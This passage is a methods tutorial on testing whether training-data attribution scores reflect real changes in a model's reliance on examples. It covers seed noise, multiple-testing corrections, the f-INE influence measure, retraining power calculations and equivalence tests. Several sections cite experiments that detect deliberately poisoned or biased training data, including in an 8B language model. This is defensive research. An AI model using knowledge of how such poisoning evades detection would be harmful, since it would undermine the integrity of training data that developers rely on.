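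At this point, the analyst should also decide how large a change would matter. A rise of 0.018 nats would increase a 40% probability of abstaining to about 40.7%. A developer who doesn't care about a difference of 0.7 percentage points can stop here, unless the example is one of many whose scores rose together. If the scores are cosines or correlations, only retraining can show the size of the effect.

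### Step 2: Recompute both scores under the same conditions

Both scores should come from the same code, with the same damping, projection dimension, number of checkpoints and query. If the estimator samples at random, running it several times on the same weights shows how much of the change could come from sampling alone.

The query must contain the same questions both times, not just the same kind of question. When Habibi and colleagues fitted their regression to different samples of 2,000 prompts, any two samples shared between two and four of their five highest-ranked features. They therefore recommend larger prompt sets.

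If the rise persists, swapping the score's factors one at a time can suggest whether it came from the gradients, the curvature or the damping.

### Step 3: Compare the change with the noise floor

The noise floor is the spread of score changes between runs that differ only in seed. To measure it, the analyst trains each version several times and scores the example in every run. Suppose five seeds per version give these scores:

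| Version | Scores, in nats | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Second | 0.008, 0.012, 0.020, 0.029, 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

Two runs of the second version can differ by 0.023, which is more than the 0.018 difference between the two versions' average scores, so comparing one run of each version would have been weak evidence of a change. The difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.0045 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005 to 0.031, so the average score has probably risen.

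The second version needs its own training runs with different random seeds because its scores vary ten times as much as the first version's. A developer without the resources to repeat pretraining can repeat only the fine-tuning, but this leaves out variation from pretraining.

Extra checkpoints from the same training run can't replace extra seeds, because whatever was unusual about a run can affect all of its checkpoints. Twenty checkpoints from each of five runs still amount to five independent observations. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies language models trained with random rewards, treats each training seed as one independent observation and averages results over the checkpoints within a seed before comparing seeds.

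### Step 4: Correct for the number of examples searched

Step 3 is a fair test of whether the average score rose if the analyst picked the treaty example before seeing any scores. It is not a fair test if the analyst picked the example because it had the largest rise among 10,000, since about 500 of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none had really changed.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 examples and a significance level of 0.05, a change must have a p-value below 0.000005 to be significant. If the errors are normal, the change must be at least about 4.6 standard errors. Five seeds per version are too few to check whether the errors are normal that far from the mean.

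The analyst can instead shuffle the labels of the runs. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. For each division, the analyst computes the change in every example's score, in standard errors, and records the largest. If the real division gives a larger maximum than any other except its mirror image, the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%, which accounts for having searched all the examples for the largest change. With three seeds per version there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 10%.

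A shuffle test requires the runs of the two versions to be interchangeable if nothing has changed. Equal averages don't guarantee this, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* points out about a similar test for paired runs. In the table above, the second version is much noisier, so a shuffle test might detect the difference in noise rather than a difference in averages.

Fresh seeds avoid much of this difficulty. The analyst picks, say, 20 candidates from the first set of runs and tests only those on new runs. Holm's method then compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

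For a longer list, the analyst may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the examples selected. Lin, Zhang and colleagues do this with "knockoffs" in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022). They train models on random subsets of the data and fit a regression that predicts a model's output from the examples in its subset. For every real example, they add a dummy, which they assign to subsets at random in the same way but never use in training. The dummies' coefficients show how large a coefficient can get by chance.

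In tests with deliberately poisoned data, 95% to 100% of the examples this method selected were poisoned, and it found 54% to 100% of all the poisoned examples. But when Lin and colleagues trained each model from scratch, they needed about 12,500 models to find 50 poisoned images among 50,000.

For linear regression, theory can replace some of this computation. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) derives the distribution of the largest influence expected from random sampling, so an analyst can test whether the largest observed influence is excessive. When the data are heavy-tailed and the set size is fixed, this distribution is also heavy-tailed, so even a very large maximum may be due to chance.

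Searching through many behaviours creates the same problem as searching through many examples. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that controls the false discovery rate even when the number of behaviours to test depends on the data. A developer who tries 50 behaviour metrics before finding one that changes needs this kind of correction.

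### Building the noise into the score

*f-INE* includes the noise in its definition of influence, rather than comparing a score with its noise afterwards. Suppose someone trains a model many times and tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to leave out a set of examples, $S$. An observer sees one number from each run, such as the loss on the query, and guesses whether the run included $S$. The easier it is to guess correctly, the more influential $S$ is.

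The observer can wrongly guess that $S$ was absent (a false alarm) or that it was present (a miss). The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible miss rate, $\beta$, for each false-alarm rate, $\alpha$. If $S$ has no effect, the observer can do no better than chance, so $\beta = 1-\alpha$.

An example in the paper shows why an average can't replace the whole curve. Removing one training example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% with probability 0.1, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once should remove the first example to be sure of a gain. A developer who will train 20 models and keep the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one will gain 1%. The two trade-off curves cross, so neither example is more influential at every false-alarm rate.

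Training combines many small steps, and *f-INE* proves that under certain conditions the combined trade-off curve approaches a standard shape. This is the curve for telling apart two normal distributions with equal spread whose means are $\mu$ standard deviations apart. A single number then describes the whole curve:

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With $\mu = 1$, an observer who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate misses 74% of the runs without $S$. With $\mu = 3$, the observer misses only 9%. The sign of $\mu$ gives the direction of the influence.

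Because $\mu$ is an effect divided by its standard deviation between seeds, it can rise tenfold while the effect stays the same. If removing an example changes the target by 0.02 nats and the standard deviation is 0.03, $\mu$ is about 0.67. If the next version has the same effect but a standard deviation of 0.003, $\mu$ is about 6.7.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the *f-INE* algorithm estimates it from one. At each checkpoint, it computes how well the query gradient aligns with the gradients of a random batch of training data, once with $S$ added to the batch and once with a batch that excludes $S$. It subtracts a second model's corresponding values to reduce the correlation between checkpoints. It then treats the results from all the checkpoints as samples from the "with" and "without" distributions, computes $\mu$ at every possible threshold, and keeps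 the one with the largest absolute value.

### How well f-INE works

The researchers first trained a small network on handwritten digits with two data orders that differed only in the positions of the first two images of the digit 1. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn gave one of these images a high score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. The *f-INE* scores were mostly consistent. But training order can change an example's real effect on a particular run. Because the researchers compared scores only with other scores, they showed that *f-INE* is steadier but did not show that the other methods were wrong about each run.

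The larger experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and the 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden. The top fifth of the *f-INE* ranking contained over 60% of these instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a language-model version of TracIn that averages cosine similarities. A random ranking would place 20% of them in the top fifth.

Over three seeds, the average coefficient of variation was 64% lower for *f-INE* scores than for LESS scores. But a few scores near zero can dominate this average, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation.

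Keeping the largest $\mu$ over all thresholds is a weakness, because it favours thresholds where chance has exaggerated the difference. Suppose one of 100 values with $S$ exceeds a threshold, compared with five of 100 without it. The formula gives a $\mu$ with a magnitude of about 0.68, although chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. If no value in one of the two groups exceeds the threshold, the formula gives an infinite $\mu$, so an implementation needs a cap.

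If the two distributions had the standard normal shape, every threshold would give the same $\mu$ apart from noise, and there would be no reason to prefer the largest. In one case study, *f-INE* gave a subtly biased instruction a score of 2.64, while LESS ranked it low because the average similarities with and without it were close. The researchers attribute the high score to a long tail in one of the distributions. The tail may well help find poisoned data, but it departs from the shape that justifies summarising influence with one number.

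The other weakness is that the paper uses steps from one run in place of separate runs. It acknowledges that these samples are "not strictly independent" and tries to remove their common trend. If neighbouring values still had a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decayed geometrically with distance, the average of 100 checkpoints would be about as precise as the average of five independent values.

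Even if the steps were independent, they could not show how a new seed would change the whole run. Both models in the algorithm also train on the full dataset, including $S$. The "without" samples leave $S$ out of only the batch used for the comparison, so they can't show how the model would have developed without $S$. The *f-INE* score is therefore better suited to choosing candidates for retraining than to replacing retraining.

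### Step 5: Retrain both versions with and without the example

A change in reliance is a difference of differences:

$$\Delta\,\text{reliance} = (\text{with} - \text{without})_{\text{second version}} - (\text{with} - \text{without})_{\text{first version}}.$$

Each term is an average over seeds of the target quantity or the behaviour metric. For example, the average log-probability of "I don't know" might be:

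| Version | With the example | Without it | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.000 | −1.002 | 0.002 |
| Second | −0.800 | −0.820 | 0.020 |

The second version gives this reply a much higher log-probability even without the example, so most of the 0.200 rise has another cause. Reliance on the example rose by 0.018.

The analyst should replace the example with a neutral one instead of deleting it. Deleting it can shift every later example to a different position, so the two runs would soon train on different batches.

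For some questions, comparing the two versions takes less computation if an analyst uses saved checkpoints instead of retraining. Lesci and colleagues estimated memorisation this way, and an analyst could apply their method to both versions and subtract one estimate from the other. But the method measures how training on a text affects the prediction of that same text, so it can't show whether the treaty example changed abstention.

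### How many runs are needed?

Suppose the scores predict a change in reliance of $\delta = 0.018$ nats, and the target quantity has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.03$ between seeds. With $n$ independent runs in each of the four cells of the table, the difference of differences has a standard error of $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level, $\delta$ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

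$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 4\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 87.2.$$

The test therefore needs 88 runs in each of four cells, or 352 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.018 nats in just one version would take 44 runs in each of two cells, or 88 in total. Detecting a change in reliance takes four times as many runs as detecting reliance of the same size.

Using the same seeds for the runs with and without the example can reduce the number of runs needed. Each pair of runs starts from the same weights and uses the same batches apart from that example, so much of their random variation may cancel. If their results have a correlation of $r$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-r$. With $r = 0.9$, about nine runs per cell are enough, or ten after correcting for the small sample.

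The analyst must measure this correlation because tiny differences between runs can grow during training. In Speck and Shepard's experiment, pairing on seed barely helped when they compared the loss barriers for the two fluent passages. With no correlation, the requirement is still 88. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) also warns that fixing the seed often doesn't make training on graphics processors exactly repeatable.

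That guide recommends first running about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, which already includes the effect of the correlation. But with only ten pairs, and assuming normal errors, the true standard deviation could plausibly be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the calculation gives nine runs per cell, the number actually needed could therefore be anywhere from five to 30.

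These formulas also assume well-behaved errors. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) show in *How Many Random Seeds?* that, in reinforcement learning, the stated error rates of common tests can be wrong when the tests' assumptions don't hold. If a few runs in each cell collapse, for instance, the analyst should plan for more runs or use a test that suits such data.

Detecting a change in a behaviour metric can take even more runs than detecting one in the log-probability. If the abstention rate moved in proportion to the probability, the predicted change would be about 0.7 percentage points. With a standard deviation of two percentage points between seeds and no pairing, detecting this change would take about 240 runs per cell. Asking more questions in each run reduces the error in that run's abstention rate, but not the variation between seeds.

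### When the test finds no change

A result that is not statistically significant may only mean that the experiment was too small. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that an experiment would detect with a given probability. At 80% power and 5% significance, it is about 2.8 times the standard error. With ten unpaired runs per cell, it is 0.053 nats, nearly three times the predicted change of 0.018. An experiment of this size would detect a true change of 0.018 nats only about 16% of the time.

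The same caution applies to behaviour that never appears. *Probe with Participation Trophies* notes that zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%.

To show that a change is small, the analyst needs an equivalence test. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin, the smallest change that would matter. If the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between minus and plus the margin, the analyst can conclude at the 5% level that the change is smaller than the margin.

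Suppose the margin is 0.018 nats and the estimated change in reliance is 0.003:

| Unpaired runs per cell | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.028 to 0.034 | Unclear |
| 88 | −0.008 to 0.014 | The change is smaller than 0.018 |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but only the larger experiment rules out the predicted change. If the true change is exactly zero, 96 runs per cell are needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. Halving the equivalence margin to 0.009 raises the number to about 380.

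An estimate of 0.010 with a standard error of 0.002 would show that reliance rose, but by less than the margin.

### When single examples are too weak

The full training set often hides the effect of a single example. In one poisoning experiment by Lin and colleagues, removing up to half of the training data at random did not change the model's score for the wrong label the poison was meant to produce. The score changed only when the model was trained on smaller subsets.

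Testing a group of examples together can make the effect large enough to measure. The number of runs needed falls with the square of the effect, so if the change in reliance is ten times as large for ten examples together as for one, the calculation gives about one run per cell instead of 88. In practice, the analyst still needs a handful of runs to estimate the noise. If the examples are redundant, the group's effect can be even larger.

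The analyst should choose the group before retraining, then remove it from both versions and compare the results with those of removing a random group of the same size.

Once a group shows an effect, testing smaller groups within it can narrow down the source. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups and looked first for influential groups, then for influential reviewers within them. With about 1,500 models, this method found 60% of the poisoned sources and produced almost no false positives, while searching directly among individual reviewers had not yet found any.

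Another approach is to remove different fractions of the group, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. This shows how the model's behaviour changes as more examples are removed. If nothing changes until the last quarter is removed, the examples are probably redundant. If the effect is linear, this approach needs twice as many runs as testing only 0% and 100% to measure the slope equally well.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied language models that play chess. They left the games intact but varied the share of responses to check that counted towards the training loss, from 0% to 70%. Removing these moves from the loss delayed the skill of responding to check, but removing equally many random moves did not, so the delay came from the particular moves they removed.

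They found that the odds of a legal reply to check followed a simple mixture:

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \times \text{odds}(1) + (1-f) \times \text{odds}(0),$$

where $f$ is the fraction kept. Suppose the odds are 9 with all of the moves and 1 with none. Keeping 30% gives odds of 3.4. Measured in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds), removing 70% of the data has then produced only 44% of the full effect. A comparison between two versions should therefore use the same dose in both. The formula was less accurate for most of the other skills they tested, unless they fitted an extra parameter.

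Their experiment also measured a real change in reliance. As the models improved on the rest of the data, the gap between models with all the moves and models with none widened by 1.39 logits, or a fourfold change in the odds ratio. For models that kept 30% of the moves, the gap widened by only 0.22 logits. They compared models with the same loss on other positions so that differences in general progress wouldn't distort the gap.

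Using only a few seeds still limits this approach. In Marosi and Antal's test of a seven-billion-parameter model on facts about capital cities, the effects measured with two seeds differed by 0.31 logits. A difference of 0.22 logits between two versions of that model could easily be noise.

### What each outcome shows

In the table below, the score counts as changed if the change remained after steps 2 to 4. Reliance means the difference of differences in the behaviour metric. It does not mean the abstention rate itself, because that can rise for reasons unrelated to the example.

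| Attribution score | Reliance, measured by retraining | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed in the same direction | The model's behaviour depends on the data to a different degree. Retraining gives the size of the change. |
| Changed | Changed in the opposite direction | The score is misleading for this behaviour. |
| Changed | Change smaller than the margin | The change in score does not reflect a change in reliance large enough to matter. Measuring the target quantity as well can show why. |
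| Changed | Not detected, test too weak | Reliance may or may not have changed. The analyst should report the minimum detectable effect. |
| No clear change | Changed | Reliance changed, and the score failed to show it. |
| No clear change | Change smaller than the margin | Any change in reliance is too small to matter on this metric. |
| No clear change | Not detected, test too weak | There is no evidence of a change, but a change large enough to matter is still possible. |
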